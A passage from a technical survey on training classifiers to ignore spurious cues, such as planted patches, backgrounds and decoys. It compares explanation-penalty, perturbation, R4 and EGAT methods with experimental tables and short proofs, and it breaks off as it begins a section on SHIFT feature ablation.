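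The second dataset, Iris-Cancer, joins two standard tables. Each of its 100 rows contains 30 measurements of a breast tumour and 4 measurements of an iris flower, and each diagnosis is paired with the same species of iris throughout. The network's average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. After training with those four columns marked as irrelevant, the network had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them.

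The third was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch covers 4×4 pixels, and in the training images its shade is $255-25y$ for the digit $y$, so a zero has a white patch and a nine has a very dark one. In the test images the shade is random. Without a penalty, the network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty applied to the patches, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level it reaches on digits without patches.

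None of the three training sets contained disambiguating data, so the masks supplied information that the labels did not. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had planted the cues themselves and knew exactly where to draw the masks, and because each cue occupied its own pixels or columns.

### Retraining to expose other rules

When nobody knows which parts of the input are irrelevant, the same loss can help find candidates. Ross and colleagues first train a model without masks. For each training example, they mark the input dimensions with the largest gradients as irrelevant, typically those with gradients at least 0.67 times the largest. They then train a new model with these masks, add the dimensions where its gradients are largest, and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. A subject expert then picks the model whose reasons make the most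 sense.

On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. The third could use neither rule, and it had noisy explanations and low accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round recovered the accuracy of clean data, although by the last round the network was beginning to use the patches again in some cases. On Iris-Cancer, the later models did worse than the first on the training data but better on the test data without flowers.

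The Iris-Cancer result also shows why a person has to choose the model. Selecting the model with the highest training accuracy would have meant taking the one that relied on the flowers. On a fourth dataset, newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable from round to round, but the words with the greatest weight remained mostly plausible, so an expert reading them might have had trouble choosing between the models.

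The procedure works best when the first model relies almost entirely on the cue. If that model uses the patch and the lesion about equally, its gradients will be large on both, and the next round will discourage the model from using either.

### Replacing the gradient

Input gradients are cheap, but they describe only the effect of very small changes, one pixel at a time. Several later methods keep the general form

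$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{explanation of the model},\ \text{human marking}\big)$$

and put a different attribution into the second term. The attribution used in the penalty is the *guided attribution*. All the others are non-guided, because training does not act on them directly.

*Interpretations are useful* (2019) introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which works with groups of input features. Contextual decomposition goes through the network layer by layer, splits each layer's output into a part that comes from the chosen group and a part that comes from everything else, and ends with one score for the whole group. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) explains that a person can therefore penalize interactions between features as well as single features. For example, each word in a newspaper's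 standard closing phrase may be harmless, while the whole phrase reveals which newspaper printed the article.

CDEP's developers claimed that it also needed less computation than earlier penalties. Its weakness is that someone has to write decomposition rules for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes a competing penalty based on an attribution method called expected gradients, notes that CDEP may therefore be difficult or impossible to use with some architectures, including attention-based ones. This limitation is more serious than it may have seemed in 2019, since most language models now use attention.

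Another option is Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of an image network. It weights each of the layer's activation maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The heatmap is easier to read than a map of pixel gradients, and training with it takes less computation because the calculation doesn't have to go back to the input. But Grad-CAM assumes that each position in the late layer mainly carries information from the same position in the image. Bassi and colleagues report that networks can easily learn to break this assumption when the training loss depends on the heatmap, so the heatmap can highlight the lesion while the network uses information from the patch. In their experience, penalties worked better with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the class score back through every layer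 to the input pixels.

Some methods reward attention to the core signal. HINT (human importance-aware network tuning) compares a Grad-CAM heatmap with a mask of the relevant region. In the version described in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), the added loss is the squared difference between the two. This sets a target value for every pixel, although the annotator only marked which pixels matter. A ranking loss would be less strict, penalizing the model only when an unimportant region scores higher than an important one. Neither version directly stops the model from also using an unwanted cue.

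Another approach changes the training data and leaves the loss alone. In the method of counterexamples, a person marks an irrelevant patch of an image, and software adds a copy of the image to the training set with the same label but random values in that patch. This creates disambiguating data artificially and works with any kind of model.

### Comparing the methods

Friedrich and colleagues describe all of these methods as versions of one interactive loop. The procedure selects an example, the model makes a prediction, and software explains the prediction. A person then corrects the prediction or the explanation, and training revises the model. The methods differ mainly in the type of explanation and in whether they use penalties, rewards or added data.

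The experiment compared six methods on Decoy MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. The examples were chosen at random and the masks came from the known positions of the patches, so the experiment tests how well each method uses a correction, but not whether people can give good ones. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs. The last two columns show a control experiment in which the masks covered a strip at the top or bottom of the image that contained neither the object nor the patch. These masks provide no useful correction, so accuracy should stay about the same as in standard training.

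| Method | Digits, correct masks | Clothing, correct masks | Digits, change with useless masks | Clothing, change with useless masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.9% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Input-gradient penalty (Ross) | 98.8% | 89.4% | +3.3 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | −4.2 | +7.9 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | −22.1 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | +17.8 | +12.2 |
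| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | +4.1 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | +0.3 | −1.2 |

The Ross penalty, the oldest of the six, matched the accuracy of a network trained on images without patches (98.8% for digits and 89.1% for clothing). HINT did not help on the clothing images, and Friedrich and colleagues think this is because rewarding attention to the object was not enough to overcome the patch's influence.

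The control experiment is more damaging to CDEP. On the digits, useless masks improved its accuracy by 17.8 percentage points and correct ones by 18.2, so almost none of the gain can come from the human judgement. The rest must come from something else about the method, perhaps a general smoothing effect like the one Drucker and Le Cun found. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP probably fails this basic check. With the influence-function penalty, which requires second derivatives, useless masks seem to have made training collapse. That penalty was also slow and hard to tune, even with good masks.

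When the masks covered only the top half of each patch, the Ross penalty still gained 19.6 points on the digits and 24.2 on the clothing, compared with 19.9 and 31.1 for full masks. This agrees with the finding of Ghitu and colleagues that small masks do little harm. The gain from counterexamples on the clothing images fell much more, from 29.4 points to 3.4, because the added copies still contained half of the patch.

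The two studies agree less about how many masks the Ross penalty needs. Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen were enough to overcome the patches, whereas Ghitu and colleagues found that its performance fell quickly as they removed masks. Ghitu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is a stricter test, and the training settings differed too. The Toy Color results suggest that how often the annotated examples appear in the batches may also matter.

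In another test, the networks trained normally for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), until they relied strongly on the patch, and only then was each method turned on. The networks recovered with every method except CDEP and the influence-function penalty. With the Ross penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before rising again. Recovery after normal training matters in practice because designers often discover a cue only after training the model.

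Friedrich and colleagues also measured the share of pixels in the marked region whose attribution was above a threshold, such as the average over all test images. On the digits, the Ross penalty reduced this share from 23.1% to 0.0% with input gradients, from 38.7% to 13.3% with Grad-CAM, and from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME, which hides pieces of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The input-gradient share fell the most proportionally because training minimizes those gradients. The remaining LIME score is harder to interpret because accuracy had fully recovered, so either the network still used the patch a little or LIME was wrong about it.

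The results were less encouraging on photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 collection, where the coloured patches were a real feature of the data. None of the six methods improved test accuracy, which was 88.4% with standard training and 88.1% with the Ross penalty. The share of the patch highlighted by input gradients still fell from 33.2% to 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues regard this drop as an improvement in the explanations, but it is weak evidence of reduced reliance because they didn't test what happens to a prediction when only the patch changes.

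Heatmaps of a network trained to ignore the patches revealed another cue in the lesion photographs, the dark corners of some images, which the researchers had not known about. They see this as a benefit of the interactive loop because a person could now mark the corners too, though the network can keep using them until someone does.

### Photographs with rough boxes

Decoy MNIST and similar datasets have small images and exact masks. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, instead used two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. The classifier has to name every kind of object in a photograph, and there may be several. The masks are boxes around the objects, which mark what is relevant, so a penalty applies to the area outside them.

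They compared four losses. One is a generalized form of the Ross penalty, which squares the attributions outside the box and puts no demand on those inside. The second, called L1, measures the absolute difference between the heatmap and the box, so it pushes the model to highlight the whole box evenly. The third rewards attributions inside the box and ignores those outside, which means that it puts no direct pressure on an unwanted cue. The last is their own Energy loss. If $M_{hw}$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $A^+_{hw}$ is the positive part of the attribution at row $h$ and column $w$, it maximizes

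$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,A^{+}_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^{+}_{hw}},$$

the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the box. The abbreviation stands for energy-based pointing game. The model can concentrate on any part of the box, so it doesn't have to highlight the strips of background that a box always includes.

The Energy loss gave the best combination of EPG and classification performance for every type of network tested. It was also robust to inaccurate boxes. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly changed its results but made those of the L1 loss markedly worse. This fits the earlier evidence that marking too little as irrelevant is safer than marking too much.

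Annotating a small share of the images was enough to change the heatmaps. With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), EPG rose by up to 23 percentage points. The F1 score, which measures classification performance by combining missed objects and false alarms, fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

These gains are mostly in the quantity that the loss optimizes. Classification improved in some configurations, by up to 1.4 points of F1, but more often there was a trade-off between the two. Rao and colleagues explain that the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so the surroundings remain useful evidence, and a model that stops using them has a harder task.

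Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) repeated part of this work in a reproducibility study. They had limited computing time, so they used only COCO, ran each experiment once, and trained 18 of the 480 guided configurations. They confirmed that the Energy loss gave the best EPG scores and tolerated enlarged boxes. They also confirmed that a few annotations help, although the trend was less clear than in the original. When they applied the generalized Ross penalty at the network's final layer, it either made both scores worse or improved the heatmaps but made classification worse. They couldn't check the third loss because training with it broke down numerically. They also couldn't check the results that used a different measure of overlap, because the original code lacked the necessary thresholds.

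EPG is also flawed because larger boxes get higher scores almost automatically. The correlation between box size and score was 0.82. On 100 test images, the average EPG was 0.35, but only 0.16 of the positive attribution fell on the object itself. A high EPG for a couch that fills the picture is therefore weak evidence of what the model uses.

Sauter and colleagues also questioned whether a model should always ignore an object's surroundings. They showed people six cropped objects, such as a car that could have been real or a toy, and then the full photographs. People changed their answers 99 times, and 80% of these changes corrected a wrong answer. The researchers chose the images to make this point, so the figures don't generalize to all photographs, but they do show that marking everything outside a box as irrelevant may discard useful evidence.

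The most informative experiment for unwanted reliance used Waterbirds-100, a version of the bird photographs in which every training image has the expected background, so the labels fit the backgrounds as well as the birds. Rao and colleagues trained some networks with the bird marked as relevant and tested whether those networks could classify birds. They trained others with everything except the bird marked as relevant and tested whether those could classify backgrounds. Only a random 1% of the training images had bounding boxes.

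The hardest test images showed waterbirds on land. Without guidance, the network answered "water" for 43.4% of them. With the Energy loss, this figure rose to 56.1% when the bird was marked as relevant and fell to 37.2% when the background was. The training images and labels were identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the human judgement about whether the inside or outside of the boxes matters. The spread across four runs was about 4 points with the bird marked and 2 with the background marked, which is small compared with the gap. In the reproduction, marking the bird raised the figure from 40.5% to 55.0% in a single run.

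Guidance only partly changed the rule the network learned. Accuracy of 56.1% is little better than chance with two classes, and the network still misclassified almost half of the waterbirds on land. Yang's method, which used a relevance map for every training image, did much better on this kind of data. Part of the gap may come from annotating only 1% of the images, but the networks, losses and validation data also differed.

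## Why a small gradient at the training points is not enough

Suppose a model's output depends on an unwanted cue $x$ through

$$f(x)=3x^2-2x^3 ,$$

and that the cue is either absent ($x=0$) or fully present ($x=1$) in every training image. The derivative is $6x(1-x)$, which is zero at both values, so a penalty on the input gradient is zero too. Yet changing the cue from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1. If the output is the probability that a lesion is benign, the patch decides the diagnosis, and the gradients at the training images give no sign of it.

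Training can easily produce such a curve. Using the patch lowers the cross-entropy, and the penalty only requires a flat response at the training images, so a model that is flat there and steep in between can keep both low. Heo and colleagues produced this result with a small network and two-dimensional data, in which the horizontal coordinate should decide the class and the vertical coordinate is the cue. After training with a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical around every training point but curved elsewhere, so moving a point up or down could still change its predicted class.

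The boundary straightened when they added strong weight decay, the term in the loss of Ross and colleagues that keeps all the parameters small.

### Smoothing the whole model

The opening example shows why weight decay helps. The gradient is zero at both ends, so it has to rise and fall in between for the output to change. If the second derivative never exceeds $L$ in size, the gradient at a distance $t$ from either end is at most $Lt$, and the output can change by at most $L/4$ between 0 and 1. A change of 1 therefore needs a second derivative of size at least 4 somewhere, and in the cubic it reaches 6. If training kept the second derivative below 1 in size, the cue could move the output by no more than 0.25.

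Weight decay smooths the model's response to everything, including the lesion. Distinguishing a cancerous border from a harmless one may require a sharp response to small differences, which a model that is too smooth can't learn.

Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a way of fitting functions to data in which smoothness is an explicit setting. They consider a core input $x_1$ and a cue $x_2$, and measure the similarity of two inputs by

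$$k(x,\tilde x)=\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}\Big).$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ controls how far input $i$ has to move before the output can change much. They don't fix the length scales but give each $\theta_i^{-2}$ a Gamma distribution with mean $a/b$. Along with the labels, they supply the information that the derivative with respect to the cue is zero at every training point, as if a gradient penalty had worked perfectly. For the fitted function they derive

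$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta a}{b}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a quantity that grows like the polynomial inside it. The only way to make the right-hand side small for every input is to make $a/b$ small, which means long length scales and a very smooth function. One could solve the problem by giving the cue its own long length scale, but a deep network has no separate smoothness setting for each input.

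This result describes how the change scales with smoothness, but it doesn't hold for every dataset. If all the labels are zero, for instance, the fitted function is zero everywhere and the cue has no effect, however small the length scales are.

Heo and colleagues also analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(z,0)$, so its gradient is zero whenever $z$ is negative. For example, suppose a unit computes $\max(c-0.5,\,0)$ from the brightness $c$ of the patch. On an image with $c=0$ it adds nothing to the gradient, but at $c=1$ it outputs 0.5. A gradient penalty has no effect on such a unit on images where it is inactive. Their bound on the resulting change in the output grows with the squared size of the network's weights, which weight decay reduces.

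Ghitu and colleagues later found signs of the same dependence in practice. On the version of DecoyMNIST with a patch in the corner, they varied the share of training images with masks and the amount of weight decay. The accuracy of the earlier methods hardly changed with the share of masks, but it fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its tuned value. They suspect that weight decay produced most of the benefit of many earlier methods, or was at least necessary for their success.

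Ghitu and colleagues found that the Ross penalty and the perturbation method deteriorate quickly when masks are scarce. But they also reduced the weight decay in proportion to the share of masks in that experiment, so part of the decline may come from weaker smoothing.

### Training on altered cues

Heo and colleagues propose to change the marked region during training and require the model to keep giving the right answer. With $m_n$ as the mask of image $x_n$, $y_n$ as its label and $\ell$ as the usual loss, they minimize

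$$\sum_n\Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

The perturbation $\epsilon$ can change each pixel by at most $\kappa$, and multiplying it by the mask confines it to the marked region. The second term is the largest loss such a perturbation can cause, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

In the opening example, a perturbation with $\kappa=1$ can turn $x=0$ into $x=1$, which changes the output by 1, so the reliance shows up in the loss. With $\kappa=0.1$, the output changes by only 0.028. The perturbations therefore have to be about as large as the changes in the cue that worry the designers.

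Finding the most damaging change exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations. The simplest, Avg-Ex, adds random noise to the marked pixels several times and averages the losses. It takes little compute, but random noise is seldom close to the most damaging change.

PGD-Ex searches for the worst case using projected gradient descent, a standard technique from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail). It computes how the loss changes with each marked pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\kappa$. Heo and colleagues repeat this seven times for each image. The search can get stuck at a change that is only locally the worst, so it may underestimate the maximum loss.

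IBP-Ex errs in the other direction. It uses interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single image. If a marked pixel can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a unit that computes $\max(2x-1,\,0)$ outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the next layer works with that range. The final layer gives each class a lowest and a highest possible score. The loss combines the lowest score of the correct class with the highest scores of the others, so a small loss guarantees the right answer for every permitted change to the marked pixels.

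The ranges are usually too wide because the calculation treats related quantities as independent. For example, $x-x$ is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from $-1$ to $1$ when $x$ lies between 0 and 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

Their second theorem, also about Gaussian processes, says when perturbation training makes strong smoothing unnecessary. It uses a number $C$ for the gaps that training has left. From any possible input, one moves along the cue until reaching an input on which the model has a low loss, and $C$ is the longest such distance. Changing the cue then moves the output by at most

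$$2C\,\frac{a}{b}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max},$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the cue between a possible input and the nearest training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. Smoothing still tightens the bound, but if $C$ is zero the output can't change at all. However, $C$ is close to zero only if training has succeeded over nearly the whole range of the cue, so the theorem assumes much of what a designer would want to establish.

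### Many irrelevant inputs at once

Perturbation training has its own weakness when many inputs carry the same cue. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression that has $D$ irrelevant inputs, each equal to the target $y$, and one relevant input equal to $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training adds noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant input. The fitted weights are then $1/(D+K)$ for each irrelevant input and $K/(D+K)$ for the relevant one.

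With a single irrelevant input and $K=10$, the relevant weight is 10/11 (about 0.91), which is a good result. With $D=100$ irrelevant inputs, it falls to 10/110 (about 0.09), and the irrelevant inputs together get the other 0.91. This happens because the added noise averages out across inputs. The noise in a single perturbed input has variance 1, but the noise in the average of a hundred has variance 0.01, so that average predicts $y$ better than the relevant input, whose noise has variance 0.1. The same problem arises when a mask covers half an image and thousands of the masked pixels all reveal the label.

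The calculation applies only to random noise. An exact worst-case perturbation would push all hundred inputs in the same direction, so their effects would not cancel, and the output would move by $\kappa$ times their total weight. In a deep network, the search for this perturbation is not exact, and Heo and colleagues argue that it becomes harder as the marked region grows.

It is tempting to conclude that a gradient penalty would avoid the problem, but in this linear example the two methods are the same. Adding noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the marked inputs raises the expected squared error by exactly

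$$\sigma^2\sum_{d\in\text{mask}}w_d^2 .$$

The weights $w_d$ are also the input gradients, so this is a gradient penalty of strength $\sigma^2$. With a strength of 1, the irrelevant inputs would keep the same total weight of 0.91, but with 1,000, a typical value for the Ross penalty, the relevant weight rises to 0.99. The example shows that weak penalties fail when the cue is spread over many inputs, but it isn't a reason to combine the methods.

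The better reason comes from measurements on trained networks. Heo and colleagues used a harder version of Decoy-MNIST than the one with a grey patch. Each image has a handwritten digit beside a simple coloured decoy that reveals the label, and which side each appears on is random. The decoy fills half the image, and each of its pixels is informative.

The gradient penalty brought the typical size of the gradient on the decoy down to 0.0023, but its ratio to the gradient on the digit was 0.26, so the network had become insensitive to nearly everything, including the digit. With certified bounds, the ratio was only 0.05, but the gradient on the decoy was still 6.7, so the network had learned to use the digit without fully ignoring the decoy. Adding both terms to the same loss made both the gradient on the decoy and the ratio low.

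### Results on decoys, leaves and skin lesions

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, and training time on the skin-lesion images as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 1.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 2.3 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – |
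| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 4.9 |
| Certified bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 2.2 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| Certified bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | 3.5 |

On Decoy-MNIST, where the groups are the ten digits, neither method alone reached much more than 50% worst-group accuracy, while the combinations reached about 95%. When the worst-case search was combined with a gradient penalty, both had to be strong. Reducing the perturbation size from 3 to 0.1 lowered this accuracy to 30.0%, and reducing the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.0001 lowered it to 57.2%. The search also improved results with other penalties. For example, adding it to contextual decomposition raised the score from 10.0% to 64.2%.

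Heo and colleagues chose these settings on validation images in which the decoy pointed to the wrong digit, although no training image had a misleading decoy. The results above show how much depends on that choice.

The plant dataset contains photographs of leaves, about half of which have the black spots of a fungal disease. Ordinary models learn to use the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the masks cover the background. For the test, Heo and colleagues replaced every background with the average colour of the training images. The worst-case search raised worst-group accuracy from 54.8% to 78.5%. Adding a gradient penalty to the search did not help here (76.7%), although Heo and colleagues describe the combined methods as better than their parts on every dataset.

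A further test on the leaves added noise of three strengths to the backgrounds. With weak noise, the gradient penalty alone did about as well as its combination with the worst-case search (66.1% and 67.2%). With medium noise the scores were 53.4% and 60.6%, and with strong noise 34.8% and 50.8%. The gradient penalty protected the model against small changes to the background but much less against large ones, which fits the theory well. The test somewhat favours the combined method, which had seen altered backgrounds in training.

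The skin lesion images come from the ISIC collection, with 2,282 cancerous and 19,372 benign. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do, so a model can treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. The summary figure does not show accuracy separately for the three groups: cancerous, benign with a patch, and benign without one.

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancerous |
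|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Worst-case search | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 |
| Certified bounds | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

The gradient penalty raised accuracy on patch-free benign images by 11.2 percentage points and lowered it on cancers by 16.4. The share of missed cancers rose from about one in five to more than one in three. This would be a very bad trade for a screening tool, even though worst-group accuracy improved. The figure for cancers varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 11.3 points).

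The cancerous images contain no patches, so a model can only tell them apart from patch-free benign images by the lesion and its surroundings. Average accuracy over these two groups was 67.8% with ordinary training, 65.2% with the gradient penalty and 70.0% with the best combination. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy therefore came from answering "benign" more often on images without a patch. This is expected when a model stops treating a missing patch as evidence of cancer, but these models learned little more about the lesions themselves.

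Heo and colleagues also tested reliance directly for some of the methods, by painting over the patches on benign images with a colour close to the skin's. After training with the worst-case search, accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2%. With certified bounds it fell from 98.5% to 81.6%, and adding a gradient penalty gave almost the same result (from 99.6% to 82.5%). The search and the certified bounds had nearly equal worst-group accuracy (64.4% and 64.2%), but models trained with the search still relied considerably more on the patches. The standard deviations after painting were between 9.5 and 17 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but these models clearly all still used the patches.

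On about 600 photographs from six ImageNet classes, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while combining it with the worst-case search kept accuracy at 94.6%. Adding noise to the irrelevant regions then lowered accuracy by 8.9 points for the ordinary model, 6.1 for the model trained with the gradient penalty alone and 0.8 for the one trained with both. This is perhaps the best evidence from photographs that a gradient penalty alone weakens the response to the core signal without removing reliance on the irrelevant regions.

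### Penalizing the largest gradient nearby

R4, the method of Ghitu and colleagues, keeps the gradient as the thing to penalize but looks for it in a neighbourhood of each training image. The name stands for "robustly right for the right reasons". For one image, the loss is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2 .$$

The change $\xi$ affects only the marked region, and the penalty is the largest gradient on that region that any such change can produce.

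In the opening example with $\epsilon=0.1$, the largest gradient near $x=0$ is $6\times0.1\times0.9=0.54$, and by symmetry it is the same near $x=1$. The penalty is no longer zero, and training can lower it by flattening the curve. A perturbation of the same size changes the output by only 0.028, so for small neighbourhoods the gradient is a much clearer signal than the change in output.

A small neighbourhood is still not enough, because a curve could stay flat up to 0.1, climb steeply, and flatten again at 0.9. With $\epsilon=0.5$ the two neighbourhoods meet, so the penalty includes the steepest point of the cubic, where the gradient is 1.5.

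By the mean value theorem, if the gradient on the marked region stays below $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, changing that region within the neighbourhood moves the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. In the example, this bound is 0.054 and the actual change is 0.028. Ghitu and colleagues state the looser bound $\delta\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$. Their proof wrongly assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivative. In the cubic, the second derivative at $x=0$ is 6, although the gradient within 0.1 never exceeds 0.54. Their bound is still correct, because the tighter one implies it. But they also use the extra term to argue that R4 must be better than certified bounds with a gradient penalty, and the error leaves that argument unsupported.

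The separate argument for R4 from linear regression doesn't settle the matter either. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so searching the neighbourhood of a training point finds nothing that the ordinary gradient penalty would miss. The case for R4 therefore rests on the experiments.

The maximum is again infeasible to compute, and the three approximations resemble those for perturbation training. Rand-R4 tries several random changes to the marked region and keeps the largest value. Adv-R4 searches for the worst change step by step, which requires derivatives of the gradient and can underestimate the maximum. Cert-R4 uses interval arithmetic on both the forward and gradient calculations, so its result is never below the true maximum and is usually above it.

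As Ghitu and colleagues write them, these approximations measure how much the gradient changes between the training image and the altered image, not how large it becomes. In the opening example this makes no difference, because the gradient at the training points is zero. But if the output is exactly linear in the cue, the gradient never changes, and all three formulas give zero however strong the reliance is. An implementation should therefore also penalize the gradient at the training image. By the triangle inequality, the sum of the gradient's size there and the size of its change can't be smaller than the maximum in the R4 loss.

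For text, Adv-R4 replaces words from a list of known cues with other words from the same list, and penalizes the gradient with respect to those words' numerical representations. On the film reviews that began with "spielberg" or "jonah", worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with ordinary training, 64.7% with the gradient penalty and 83.0% with Adv-R4. The last two figures varied widely between runs.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy for the image datasets. The digit images are the easier version with a patch in the corner, so their results aren't comparable with the Decoy-MNIST results above. The second column shows results for small skin images in which the researchers planted coloured patches.

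| Training method | Digits, corner patch | Skin, planted patch | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Certified bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Cert-R4 had the highest score on three of the four datasets. On the real skin lesions, its lead over certified bounds with a gradient penalty was 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.2, so there is no good evidence of an improvement there. Rand-R4 did best on the lesions, but its scores on the leaves varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

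Ghitu and colleagues also tried the Ross penalty with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. This scored 85.3% on the digits, almost the same as with the plain gradient. Averaging over a neighbourhood evidently helped less than penalizing the largest gradient.

Cert-R4, the strongest version of R4, is also the hardest to use. Its worst-group accuracy dropped rapidly when the number of layers changed without retuning, probably because its intervals become very wide in larger networks. The paper reports no Cert-R4 results for the pretrained image network or the language model, where it used the other two versions. Each interval calculation takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass, but the paper gives no measured training times. Rand-R4 needs a gradient for every random change it tries, so its computation grows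 with the number of tries.

### Adversarial training with an explanation term

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine similar ideas in a method called EGAT, but they perturb the whole image and not just a marked region. Their loss has four parts:

$$L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{egl}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{reg}} .$$

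The first term is the ordinary classification loss. $L_{\text{adv}}$ penalizes differences in predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps between each image and an adversarially altered copy. $L_{\text{egl}}$ penalizes disagreement between the heatmap and a guide map of relevant regions, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ trains the model on blends of two images from the same class.

One of their theoretical results puts the problem of this section in a single line. If two images differ only in the background, by an amount $\Delta$, then

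$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\|\nabla_{\text{bg}}f(x)\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa_\Phi}{2}\|\Delta\|^2 ,$$

where $\kappa_\Phi$ limits how quickly the explanation can change. A penalty at the training points reduces only the first term on the right. In the cubic, that term is zero at $x=0$ and the second is 3 for a change of 1, which leaves plenty of room for the actual change of 1. But the proof requires the explanation to be the input gradient. EGAT stabilizes Grad-CAM heatmaps, and a stable heatmap doesn't ensure that the gradient changes slowly.

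The default guide map also contains no human judgement, because it is a greyscale copy of the photograph. Chen and colleagues reason that brightness and contrast often pick out objects, and the copy takes little effort to make. But it could backfire with an unwanted cue, because a bright patch beside a darker lesion would get a high value in the copy and training would push the heatmap towards the patch.

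EGAT was tested on everyday photographs and wildlife pictures from eight sources. On photographs from the LabelMe collection, it classified 55.7% of adversarially altered images correctly, compared with 7.3% for the best competing method. Removing the guide map left the figure at 55.7%, so the gain came from the adversarial part of the training. The guide map was supposed to make the model rely more on the regions its heatmap highlights. The paper measured this reliance by how much the model's confidence fell when those regions were removed. By that measure, the guide map increased reliance for four of the eight sources and reduced it for the other four.

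Chen and colleagues report 16% extra training time. They are presumably comparing against a method that is already slow, because the seven-step search of Heo and colleagues made training take 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, and EGAT uses ten steps.

Guide maps drawn by people made a clearer difference. With them, accuracy on two collections absent from training rose from 39.0% to 45.4% and from 46.6% to 56.8%. These experiments measured the classifier's accuracy on photographs from a new source, but none marked a particular cue and then changed it.

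## Ablating latent features that a person judges spurious

An explanation penalty acts during training, and the designers then have to check whether it removed the reliance everywhere or only close to the training examples. Feature ablation acts while the model runs. It subtracts the parts of the model's activations that a person has judged irrelevant, so later layers cannot use them, and it does not change the underlying model's parameters. The main example is SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024 for classifiers built on language models.

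### Splitting an activation into features

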